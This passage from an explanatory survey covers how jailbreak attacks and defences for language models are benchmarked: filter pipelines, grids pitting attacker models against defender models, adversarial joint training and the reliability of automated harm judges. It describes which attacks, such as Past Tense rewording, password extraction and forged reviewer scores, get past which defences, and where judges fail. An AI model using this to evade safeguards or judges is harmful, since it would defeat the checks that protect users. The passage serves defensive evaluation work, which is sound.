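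Combining filters helped when they caught different attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a very small classifier, stopped every Adaptive and Refusal prompt but few ReNeLLM prompts. Adding it to WildGuard improved safety with no further loss of usefulness. Combining methods that rewrite the input worked less well. The best pair lowered the ASR by 30.5 per cent and usefulness by 13.9 per cent. The same two methods in the opposite order lowered the ASR by only 21.9 per cent.

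The measured benefit of a defence also depends on the attack's budget. On Vicuna, Llama Guard 3 reduced SeqBreak's ASR by about a third, from 52 to 35 per cent, when the attack had three attempts per goal, but only from 100 to 97 per cent when it had 36.

Small differences between pipelines don't mean much. The Adaptive attack achieved none of its 100 goals against either target with two input filters alone, but three against each after Luo and Han added two output filters. An output filter can only remove successes, so something else in the set-up must have changed, or the table contains a mistake.

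Luo and Han also used different models to measure safety and usefulness in this part of the study. They measured the fall in ASR on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but usefulness on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so no row of the table shows the safety and usefulness of a single model.

### Tests on newer models

Luo and Han's follow-up test avoids this problem by taking both measurements on the same target. They ran the three recommended pipelines on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 goals from HarmBench, of which only 13.5 per cent overlapped with the earlier list. They also sent 250 harmless requests from XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. Neither model refused any of these without a defence. The results, in per cent, were:

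| Target | Pipeline | Average fall in ASR | Highest remaining ASR | Change in usefulness | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Safety | 100.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Usefulness | 92.3 | 1.0 | −1.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low memory | 90.4 | 21.5 | −6.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Safety | 96.3 | 16.5 | −0.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Usefulness | 96.1 | 13.0 | −2.5 | 7.2 |
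| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Low memory | 84.8 | 57.0 | −10.1 | 1.2 |

The average reductions in attack success are similar to those on the older models, which is good evidence that the pipelines still stop most of these attacks. But the average can hide a serious gap. On GPT-5.4-mini, the average reductions for the usefulness and low-memory pipelines differ by only about 2 points. Yet ReNeLLM still achieved 21.5 per cent of goals against the low-memory pipeline, while no attack achieved more than 1 per cent against the usefulness pipeline.

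The formula causes this by giving every attack equal weight, however weak it was without a defence. DSN achieved only 4 of 200 goals on undefended GPT-5.4-mini. The usefulness pipeline let one of those four through, which counts as a 75 per cent fall and lowers the pipeline's average by 5 points. A table of defences should therefore give the highest remaining ASR as well as the average fall.

The two measures of usefulness also rank the pipelines differently. The low-memory pipeline refused the fewest XSTest requests but had the largest loss on AlpacaEval. Luo and Han attribute the other pipelines' higher refusal rates to extreme borderline requests, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. A bank whose customers often ask about card details might care more about those refusals than about the AlpacaEval score. It should test with its customers' questions as well as a public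 list.

### Limits of the CASCADE results

CASCADE covers only single-message attacks. An attacker could spread a request over a conversation so that each filter receives only harmless-looking messages, and these results do not show how often that would work.

Luo and Han had good reason to use older targets, because in pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models the attacks almost never succeeded, which left little for a defence to prevent. Providers may also tighten their filters on accounts that repeatedly break the rules, so the target could change during the test. But Luo and Han chose their defences using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the two newer models are small, so the pipelines may not be the best choice for a large current model, whose remaining weaknesses could be different.

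Luo and Han also switched off step-by-step reasoning, to compare the models' basic behaviour under equal conditions. Many deployed systems leave it on. Reasoning might help a target recognise and refuse a disguised request, or help it decode the request and answer, so it is unclear whether the measured success rates are too high or too low for those systems.

The most serious limit is that Luo and Han selected the attacks on undefended models, which they acknowledge could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They argue that choosing attacks to suit each defence could look like cherry-picking, and that running all 19 attacks against every defence would have taken too many resources. Both reasons are reasonable for ranking defences against known attacks, but a 97.4 per cent fall in attack success doesn't show protection from someone who knows which filters are in place. Nasr and colleagues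 broke most of the 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks.

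## Crossing many attackers with many defenders

A bank choosing between several filters doesn't know who will attack its chatbot, so testing them against one attacker isn't enough. A tester can run every attacker against every defender and put the results in a grid, with attackers in rows, defenders in columns and an attack success rate (ASR) in each cell. The earlier results for four attacks and three defences on Vicuna form a small grid like this, although those attacks did not adapt to the defences.

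### How the choice of opponents affects a ranking

Suppose the bank tests two attackers against two defences, with these invented results:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attacker B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Defence 2 has the lower average. If the tester adds a third attacker that is a copy of B, the averages become 0.27 for Defence 1 and 0.37 for Defence 2, so Defence 1 now looks better although neither defence has changed. The ranking of the attackers can change in the same way, because adding a copy of Defence 2 would put B ahead of A.

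Many published attacks are variants of earlier ones, though exact copies are rare. A list of attacks with five GCG variants and one role-play template would favour a perplexity filter, because GCG's strings are very improbable.

An equal average assumes that every attacker on the list is equally common. If a share *q* of the bank's attackers resemble A and the rest resemble B, the expected ASR is 0.1 + 0.5*q* with Defence 1 and 0.5 − 0.4*q* with Defence 2. Defence 2 has the lower expected ASR only if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The bank may have no good estimate of *q*.

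A defence's worst case is the highest rate in its column, and adding copies of an attacker doesn't change it. This measure suits a bank that expects attackers to find out which filter it uses and choose their method accordingly. But it depends on a single cell, which may be the highest only by luck. Suppose 20 attackers each have a true success rate of 10 per cent and each fights 10 battles against the defence. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least one of them wins three or more, which would put the reported worst case at 30 per cent or higher. The tester can correct this by running the highest cell again and reporting only the new result.

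### Two large grids

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a software framework for combining attacks, defences, targets and judges. They used it to test 19 attacks and 9 defences on 49 models, which took about 3 billion tokens. Crossing all of these would give 8,379 combinations. The defences typically reduced a model's overall ASR by a third to a half, but no defence was best for safety, computation and answer quality together. Defences like SmoothLLM used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model. The perplexity filter preserved answer quality but gave weaker protection.

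Every method that needed a helper model used Llama 3.1 8B. This makes the comparison fairer, but some attacks might rank higher with a stronger helper.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, crossed 19 attacks with 29 defences on a single target, Vicuna-7B. Their 551 cells show how much the choice between average and worst case matters. Some of the ASRs, in per cent, with averages calculated from the full grid, were:

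| Defence | GCG | LAA | Past Tense | Morpheus | Average of 19 attacks | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 72 | 54 | 77 | 51 | 78 |
| RA-LLM | 2 | 52 | 35 | 5 | 13 | 52 |
| ICD | 2 | 23 | 53 | 5 | 15 | 53 |
| Backdoor Alignment | 22 | 19 | 43 | 41 | 16 | 43 |
| Perplexity filter | 3 | 63 | 36 | 55 | 27 | 63 |

RA-LLM, which checks a message after removing parts of it, has the lowest average attack success rate of all 29 defences but ranks only seventh on its worst case. Backdoor Alignment, which trains the model to behave safely when a hidden trigger is present, has the best worst case, but one attack still succeeds against it 43 per cent of the time.

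That attack is Past Tense, which rewords the request. It succeeded on 54 per cent of goals without a defence and on at least 35 per cent against each of the 29 defences. GCG's rate ranged from 2 to 46 per cent depending on the defence, so a bank that tested only against GCG could easily conclude that its filter had solved the problem.

Chen and colleagues conclude that defences often fit particular attacks and fail against others. They give the perplexity filter as an example, but they report two different attack success rates against it for Morpheus, a multi-turn attack, with 33 per cent in their discussion and 55 per cent in their grid. The grid also has no column for harmless requests and covers only one permissive target.

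### Security Arena's grid of three models

In Security Arena, a model writes the attacks live and learns from each reply. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Each defender was a target model with a role and a task, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and had no separate filter.

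Each attacker fought each defender five times in each of 21 scenarios, which makes 945 battles. A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the attacker's first success, as judged by a fixed check for that scenario. The attacker sees its earlier messages, the defender's replies and feedback from the check, while the defender starts every round with no memory of earlier rounds. A bank customer could create the same situation by opening a new chat after each refusal.

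The attackers won this many battles, out of 105 in each cell:

| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Total of 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 16 | 22 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 7 | 24 | 38 |
| Total of 315 | 25 | 30 | 53 | 108 of 945 |

Gemini was the weakest defender overall, with an attack success rate of 16.8 per cent, compared with 9.5 for GPT-5.4 and 7.9 for Claude. But a tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have found GPT-5.4 and Gemini equally robust, at 7 losses each. With only Gemini as the attacker, GPT-5.4 lost 7 battles and Gemini lost 24. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 as defenders could easily be due to chance.

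#### Opposite weaknesses

The totals also combine scenarios in which the models have opposite weaknesses. In one, a coding assistant has to protect an earlier user's password. In another, an assistant decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker adds forged reviewer scores to the authors' reply. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with more battles:

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
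|---|---|---|---|
| Password, main grid | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Password, repeat | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Forged scores, main grid | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Forged scores, repeat | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

They chose to repeat these scenarios because the first gaps were large, so some of the gap was probably luck. Both high rates fell in the repeat, from 60 to 50 per cent and from 53 to 43 per cent, but the pattern remained. A bank worried about leaks would therefore have reason to avoid Claude in this set-up, even though it had the lowest overall ASR.

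The choice of attacker also affects the results within a single scenario. In the repeat with forged scores, GPT-5.4 as attacker won none of its 20 battles against Gemini, while Claude won 11 and Gemini itself won 15. Without Claude and Gemini as attackers, the test would not have revealed Gemini's weakness.

A defence can also work in some scenarios and not others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios with Claude as the attacker, the ASR fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. Successes with forged scores fell from 13 of 45 to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45. The paragraph's average benefit therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the test includes. In a small trial with harmless requests, the defenders gave 22 helpful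 answers out of 30 without the paragraph and 23 with it, showing no sign that it caused refusals.

#### What extra attackers add

*Adaptive Adversaries* reports that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. This overstates the value of using different attackers. The count treats two inputs as distinct unless both the scenario and the text are identical, and no two successes matched, so the combined figure is the total number of wins from three times as many battles as the best attacker had alone.

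The number of scenarios in which a defender lost at least once is more informative. With Claude as the only attacker, Claude as defender lost in 7 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 8 and Gemini in 9. Adding the other two attackers revealed no new weakness in Claude, one in GPT-5.4 and three in Gemini, bringing the totals to 7, 9 and 12.

Even these counts are uncertain, because each cell has only five battles per scenario. In a scenario where the defender plays a merchant in a game, Claude as attacker won none of its five battles against Gemini, but it won 10 of 15 in a later experiment. No wins in five battles is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43 per cent, so a cell with no wins is weak evidence that the attacker can't win.

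More battles would help, but the 945 already run took about 26,000 model calls and an average of 6.6 minutes each. Doubling the number of attackers or the battles per cell of the grid would double the number of calls and the total running time.

### More rounds and memory of earlier ones

Jain and colleagues also calculated what the ASR would have been if they had stopped the same battles sooner. The results, in per cent of battles, were:

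| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

In a one-round test, all three models would have looked nearly perfect. The rates were still rising at 15 rounds, so an attacker with more rounds would probably do better still. Claude and GPT-5.4 swap ranks between rounds 10 and 15, although the difference between them is small throughout.

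Some of this contrast comes from the choice of scenarios, because Jain and colleagues favoured tasks in which attacks could develop over several rounds. An attack that usually works on the first attempt or not at all would show a much smaller gain.

#### Attacker memory

Extra rounds give the attacker more attempts and more information. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran battles of up to 15 attempts in which only some attackers could see the earlier exchanges. Those attackers won 13 of 36 battles (36 per cent), while attackers without that memory won none of 36. Zero wins in 36 is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 10 per cent, but that is still far below 36 per cent, so repeated attempts alone can't explain the result.

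Claude won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of its 18, so the benefit of memory seems to depend on how well the attacker uses it. The experiment doesn't show which information helped, because attackers with memory saw both the defender's replies and the feedback from the success check. A real attacker who has to guess whether a leaked number is genuine might learn more slowly.

#### Defender memory

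The defender can also remember earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues tested this with Claude as the attacker and two versions of its instructions. One told it that the defender would start afresh each time, and the other that the conversation would continue. Each combination had 54 battles:

| Attacker's instructions | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| For separate sessions | 31 wins (57%) | 17 wins (31%) |
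| For one continuing conversation | 2 wins (4%) | 8 wins (15%) |

With the first set of instructions, defender memory reduced the ASR from 57 to 31 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the scenario in which the defender extracts tasks from meeting notes, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the forged-score scenario.

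For a defender with memory, 31 per cent is a safer estimate of the risk than 15 per cent, even though the lower figure comes from a test in which the attacker's instructions matched the situation. The attacker won more often with the mismatched instructions, and an attacker can use whichever works better. Memory also protects the bank only within one conversation, so a customer who can start a new chat can erase it.

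### Replaying successful attacks on other models

A tester could save money by recording the successful attacks from one column of the grid and replaying them on the other defenders. Jain and colleagues tried this with the messages from 62 winning battles. They sent each sequence three times to each of the three models, which made 558 trials. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack developed against | Replayed on Claude Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
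|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 69 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 | 74 |

Every attack sequence had already worked once on the original model, but replays on that model succeeded in 67.2 per cent of trials, which shows how much the outcome of an identical attack can vary. On the other two models, replays succeeded in 11.8 per cent of trials. A stored collection of attacks can therefore make a model look safe simply because nobody developed the attacks against it.

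Transfer was also very uneven. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked as well on Gemini as on GPT-5.4 itself, but attacks developed against Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. The 11.8 per cent average is low partly because more than half of the trials on other models used attacks developed against Gemini. If all six combinations counted equally, the average would be 17.5 per cent.

### Contests between teams

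Contests pit attackers and defenders from different groups against each other. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on secure software development in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe AI assistants. The attackers held multi-turn conversations with the assistants in head-to-head tournaments. According to its *Call for Proposals*, Amazon is keeping the five-against-five format for the second year and having the teams build agents for larger coding tasks.

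A full crossing of five attackers and five defenders has 25 pairings. If a defender's score is its average over the five attackers, each attacker has a weight of one fifth, so one unusual attacker can change the defenders' ranking.

Security Arena's own contest, held in March and April 2026, was larger. All the participants used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and competed on the harness, the software that writes the model's instructions, manages its memory and interprets its output. In all 21 scenarios, 22 attackers faced 21 defenders, including one baseline from the organisers on each side. Each pair from different teams met twice per scenario, for up to ten rounds. This produced 18,422 battles.

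After Jain and colleagues removed the battles in which a defender's software had failed, the ASR ranged from 5.7 per cent against the best defender to 32.2 per cent against the worst. The organisers' baseline was second worst, at 29.6 per cent. Every defender used the same model, so the differences must come from the harness. A grid that labels each column with only the model's name therefore omits important information about the harness.

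The best defender's figure is less certain than the others. It is based on 438 battles, about half as many as most defenders had, because its software failed in many of the rest. The next best had an ASR of 8.5 per cent over 882 battles. A crash in the bank's filter could expose customers or interrupt the service, so the failure rate should be reported with the ASR.

The scenarios that were difficult to defend were mostly the same across harnesses. When scenarios were ranked by ASR, the baseline's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the other defenders' average, where 1 is an identical order. The three-model grid had no such common pattern, as Claude was weak on passwords and Gemini was weak on forged scores. This suggests that changing the harness changes how often attacks succeed overall, while changing the model also changes which attacks succeed.

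#### Harmless requests in the contest

The organisers also tested the defenders with harmless requests. A judge model checked whether each reply answered the question and was helpful. The median team passed 96.6 per cent of these tests on the first attempt, and 99.1 per cent when allowed up to three attempts, each with a new question.

Allowing several attempts can hide over-refusal. One team passed only 70.8 per cent of tests on the first attempt but 89.6 per cent within three. The bank's customers would experience the first-attempt pass rate, since they want an answer to the question they asked.

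A team's ASR had almost no correlation with its pass rate within three attempts (0.09). The team with the 8.5 per cent ASR passed 97.8 per cent of the harmless tests at the first attempt, so low attack success didn't require frequent refusals. However, the harmless requests and the attacks came from different scenarios, and the teams may have changed their harnesses between the two tests. The organisers also didn't record which model judged the answers.

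### Adapting between rounds

Security Arena's attacker adapts by reading its past exchanges. In ACEA, the judge can add a suggestion for each side to its verdict, and ACEA passes these suggestions on in the next round.

If a side fails and the judge has made no suggestion, an optional component prompts a language model to read the last few rounds and propose a new strategy. It also searches the records of past battles for strategies that have worked for that side. Over many battles, it revises the prompt it uses for this analysis based on how much earlier versions improved results.

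Either side can ignore the hints without changing how ACEA scores it. Shen and colleagues left the hints on throughout their main experiment and reported no matching run without them, so the results don't show how much the hints helped. Security Arena's comparison of attackers with and without memory is better evidence that information from earlier rounds can matter.

Memory can also make the order of the tests matter. An attacker that keeps what it learned from Defence 1 may do better against Defence 2 only because it has had more practice. Shen and colleagues therefore cleared the attacker's memory before each new pair, and a grid needs the same precaution.

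### Training both sides together

These forms of adaptation change the text that a model receives but not its parameters. Joint training changes the parameters of the attacker, the defender or a single model that plays both roles. Its purpose is to produce better models, whereas joint testing measures existing ones. Joint training also requires access to the parameters, so, as Shen and colleagues point out, it excludes any participant whose owner won't share them.

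*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AdvGRPO. An attacker model writes several prompts for a harmful goal, a defender model replies, and a judge model scores the replies. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the kind of prompt that obtained harmful replies, and the defender more likely to reply safely. The attacker and defender alternate, each learning for ten training steps while the other stays fixed. The defender also earns rewards for helpful answers to harmless requests, because it could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

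When the attacker and defender both started without training for their roles, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker by itself first.

They tested the resulting defenders on collections of attacks that hadn't come from the training partner. They also compared them with two other joint methods, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles, and AdvGame, which trains two models on comparisons between better and worse responses. All the defenders started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first four columns give the ASR in per cent, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the defender didn't refuse:

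| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

All the methods improved safety on every collection, but by very different amounts. With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO reduced the ASR by 93 per cent on WildGuardTest but by only 39 per cent on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks. Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender than training against the smaller one.

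### Loss of variety and new opponents

During AdvGRPO training, the attacker increasingly relied on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that encourage more varied word choices. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. An attacker can vary its wording a lot while still framing every request the same way. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or adding outside jailbreaks in a variety of styles to the defender's training.

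They think this narrowness may explain why the defender did poorly against DAN. Joint training doesn't inevitably cause this weakness, since AdvGame's defender had an ASR of only 10.3 per cent on the same collection. But AdvGame's defender also refused more harmless requests, so some of its advantage may come from refusing more often in general.

The scores two models achieve against each other during training are therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the bank trains an attacker and a defender together, and the attacker learns to always pose as an auditor. The defender learns to refuse any request that mentions an audit, and the ASR falls from 60 to 5 per cent. A new attacker who poses as a customer's worried relative may still succeed as often as before, while a real auditor gets no help. The fall in ASR would look the same if the defender had learned to protect the account number from everyone.

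Similarly, a rising success rate for the attacker may mean that it has learned a generally useful method, or only that it has found a peculiarity of the defender it trained with. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their best attacker succeeded on 82 to 93 per cent of goals against three unfamiliar models. But that attacker had apparently trained against a fixed model, GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't show that jointly trained attackers transfer as well.

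A tester can check for this by freezing both models after training and running each against opponents it did not train with. These opponents should use different strategies from the training partner's, because testing against another attacker that always poses as an auditor would only reproduce the old score.

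## Accuracy of automated judges against human labels

When testers can't specify in advance what would prove that an attack worked, they usually rely on a judge model to decide. In joint training, the judge's verdicts also determine what the attacker and the defender learn. Researchers check a judge by having people label a sample of replies and counting how often the judge agrees with those labels. In recent checks, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge varied from 45 to 90 per cent, largely because the researchers chose the replies in different ways.

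### Kinds of judge

A keyword rule, such as a search for refusal phrases, checks only the target's reply and returns yes or no. Rules need almost no computing and always give the same verdict on the same text, so they remain common. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) report in *When Scanners Lie* that rules make up 82 per cent of the built-in judges in Garak, an open-source program that runs large collections of attacks on a model.

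A trained classifier is a language model trained to label replies. HarmBench's judge takes the harmful request and the reply in a fixed format and outputs "yes" or "no". A tester can also compute a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, which can also act as filters, work similarly but return "safe" or "unsafe".

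A prompted general model is an ordinary chat model given instructions for grading. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) instructed the model to judge whether the reply complied with the request by providing harmful content, and to answer in one word. Other instructions, such as ACEA's, require a graded score or a reason. A tester can adapt this kind of judge to a new goal by rewriting a few sentences, but changing the wording can also change the verdicts.

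### Accuracy, kappa and the ROC curve

Accuracy measures how often a judge agrees with the human labels. As in the bank example, it can make a poor judge look good. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on replies to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. The correct label was "safe" for 79.9 per cent of the replies, so a judge that always answered "safe" would have been 79.9 per cent accurate. The most accurate of the seven reached 83.6 per cent.

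Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Fleiss' kappa, but compares exactly two raters. Chance agreement is the probability that both would answer "unsafe" or both would answer "safe" if each answered at random but kept its own rate of "unsafe" answers. In the Chinese test, 20.1 per cent of the replies were unsafe and Llama Guard 4 flagged about 15.2 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.201 × 0.152 + 0.799 × 0.848, or about 0.71. Llama Guard 4's accuracy was 0.82, which gives a kappa of about 0.39. WildGuard had the same accuracy but a kappa of only about 0.26, because it flagged few replies and more of its agreement came from the large number of safe ones.

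Accuracy and kappa both require a yes-or-no verdict. If a judge returns a score, the tester has to choose a threshold above which a reply counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful replies caught against the share of harmless replies flagged, for every threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses. If the area is close to 0.5, no threshold will separate harmful replies from harmless ones well.

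### An audit with near-chance accuracy

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels to test whether judges stay accurate when attacks distort the replies. They picked 100 goals at random from HarmBench and attacked four openly available models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were direct prompting (repeating the plain request), GCG, PAIR, GCG-REINFORCE and Best-of-N. GCG-REINFORCE adds a judge's verdicts to GCG's search, and Best-of-N randomly changes characters in the request in up to 10,000 attempts.

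The selected attacks depend on a judge to different degrees. GCG-REINFORCE might learn to produce harmless replies that the judge labels as harmful. Best-of-N doesn't learn, but it makes many attempts, and the judge could mislabel any of them.

Labellers read the original request and the reply, then rated the reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful, and a 3 meant partial help with major caveats or gaps. As in HarmBench, a clear attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the instructions or code wouldn't work. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question test labelled the other 4,272. In a check of 90 of the paid assignments, the researchers agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts.

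Schwinn and colleagues then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of target and attack, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The judges' average accuracy was 57 per cent according to the paper's text and 53 per cent according to a figure caption.

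Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. For direct prompting, HarmBench's judge was right on 45 per cent of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent of those from Gemma 3 27B. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Accuracy also varied between topics and individual goals, so the attack success rate (ASR) will be less reliable in a test with many hard-to-judge goals. Changing the threshold didn't help much. On Llama 3.1 8B, the area under JailJudge's ROC curve was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

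The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Judges with overall accuracies of 51 to 59 per cent were right on only 17 to 30 per cent of the replies that all the other judges misjudged. Independent errors would not have produced this drop. For some goals the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

These errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected each rate for the share of flagged replies that were actually harmful. They present this as one specific case, so Best-of-N may do better on other targets.

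People's harm ratings also stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed. Schwinn and colleagues say this supports the idea that attacks break down a target's refusals without making its answers more harmful. But people rated only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the ratings couldn't show how many refusals an attack had turned into harmful answers.

### Is the judge really a coin flip?

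The title's comparison with a coin flip is accurate for this sample but not for judging in general. A judge called StrongREJECT first scored each reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only replies that scored above 0.5. This saved a lot of work but removed most of the easy cases, because most attempts end in refusals that both people and judges recognise.

StrongREJECT would have been exactly 50 per cent accurate on the balanced set, because it had flagged every reply and half were harmless. Any judge that makes similar mistakes would also score near 50 per cent, however well it recognises ordinary refusals.

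An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a set of attacks produces 9,500 harmless replies, and a first judge wrongly flags 1,400 of them. A second judge correctly clears half of those 1,400 and 99 per cent of the other 8,100, which are mostly plain refusals. The second judge has then cleared 92 per cent of all the harmless replies, but if people label only the replies the first judge flagged, they will measure the second judge's rate as 50 per cent.

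The sample is still relevant to attack success rates, because researchers count flagged replies as successes. But the audit can't show how often StrongREJECT missed harmful replies, or whether another judge would have caught them, because nobody labelled the ones it missed. The audit also didn't include a large commercial model given grading instructions, though many researchers now use one as a judge.

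Some of the figures published for *A Coin Flip for Safety* contradict each other. The introduction gives the number of labels as 6,442 in one place, but the paper's counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies add up to 6,642, which is also the total in the abstract listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper gives the harmful replies as 78 per cent and the harmless ones as 22 per cent, which is the wrong way round for these counts.

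The counts are probably right, because the paper reports that the number of replies fell with each step up the five-point scale. The harmless group covers the two lowest ratings, so it must include at least two-fifths of the replies and can't be only 22 per cent. On these counts, StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled replies is about 22 per cent, much worse than the paper's description of a "relatively balanced" split suggests. This figure depends on how many replies each attack contributed, so it shouldn't be applied to other tests.

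### How false successes accumulate

Many tests count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any of the attempts. Suppose a target never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of its replies, independently each time. The probability of at least one reported success in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*N*, which is 0.02 for one attempt, 0.18 for ten and 0.87 for 100. With 100 attempts per goal, this target would have a reported ASR of about 87 per cent.

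To keep that figure below 5 per cent with 100 attempts, the judge could misjudge at most about 1 in 2,000 harmless replies. With the 10,000 attempts that Best-of-N can make, the limit would be about 1 in 195,000. A few hundred labels are too few to confirm an error rate that low.

Real errors aren't independent, and on ordinary refusals they can be much rarer than 2 per cent. When Luo and Han sent GPT-4o 100 plain harmful requests 80 times each, HarmBench's judge flagged none of the 7,120 replies to 89 of the requests. A 2 per cent error rate would have produced about 142 false alarms among those replies.

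False successes are most likely to accumulate when an attack produces many replies that are neither clear refusals nor real help, such as vague or garbled text that seems to go along with the request. A judge may misread such replies often for some goals and never for others, so a single error rate can't predict how many goals it will get wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had an independent 22 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five was harmful would be about 70 per cent. In practice, the judge may wrongly flag all five for the same reason, so a person should still read them.

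### Human checks with higher accuracy

Luo and Han compared four judges with their own labels before choosing one for CASCADE. They took replies from ten experiments: four in which many of the automated verdicts looked doubtful, three others without a defence, and three with one. From each experiment they drew 25 replies that a majority of the judges had flagged and 25 that a majority had not. The results were:

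| Judge | Accuracy without a defence | Kappa | Accuracy with a defence | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.820 | 0.638 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 0.814 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.693 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.714 | 0.380 | 0.747 | 0.493 |
| ShieldLM | 0.694 | 0.339 | 0.787 | 0.573 |

The published accuracies match whole numbers of replies only if the first column covers 350 replies and the third covers 150. All four experiments with doubtful verdicts therefore seem to be in the first column, which would lower its accuracies, so the higher accuracies with a defence don't show that defences make judging easier. In the first column, the accuracies of HarmBench's judge and GPT-4 differ by only two replies.

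Gao tested HarmBench's judge on 596 replies from the set its developers made to validate it. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao used the majority label. The judge's accuracy was 90.1 per cent, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, the same as in Luo and Han's test with defences. Replies from newer models or unfamiliar attacks might be harder to judge.

The results for this one judge are lowest where the researchers had removed the most easy replies:

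| Study | How the researchers chose the replies | Accuracy of HarmBench's judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
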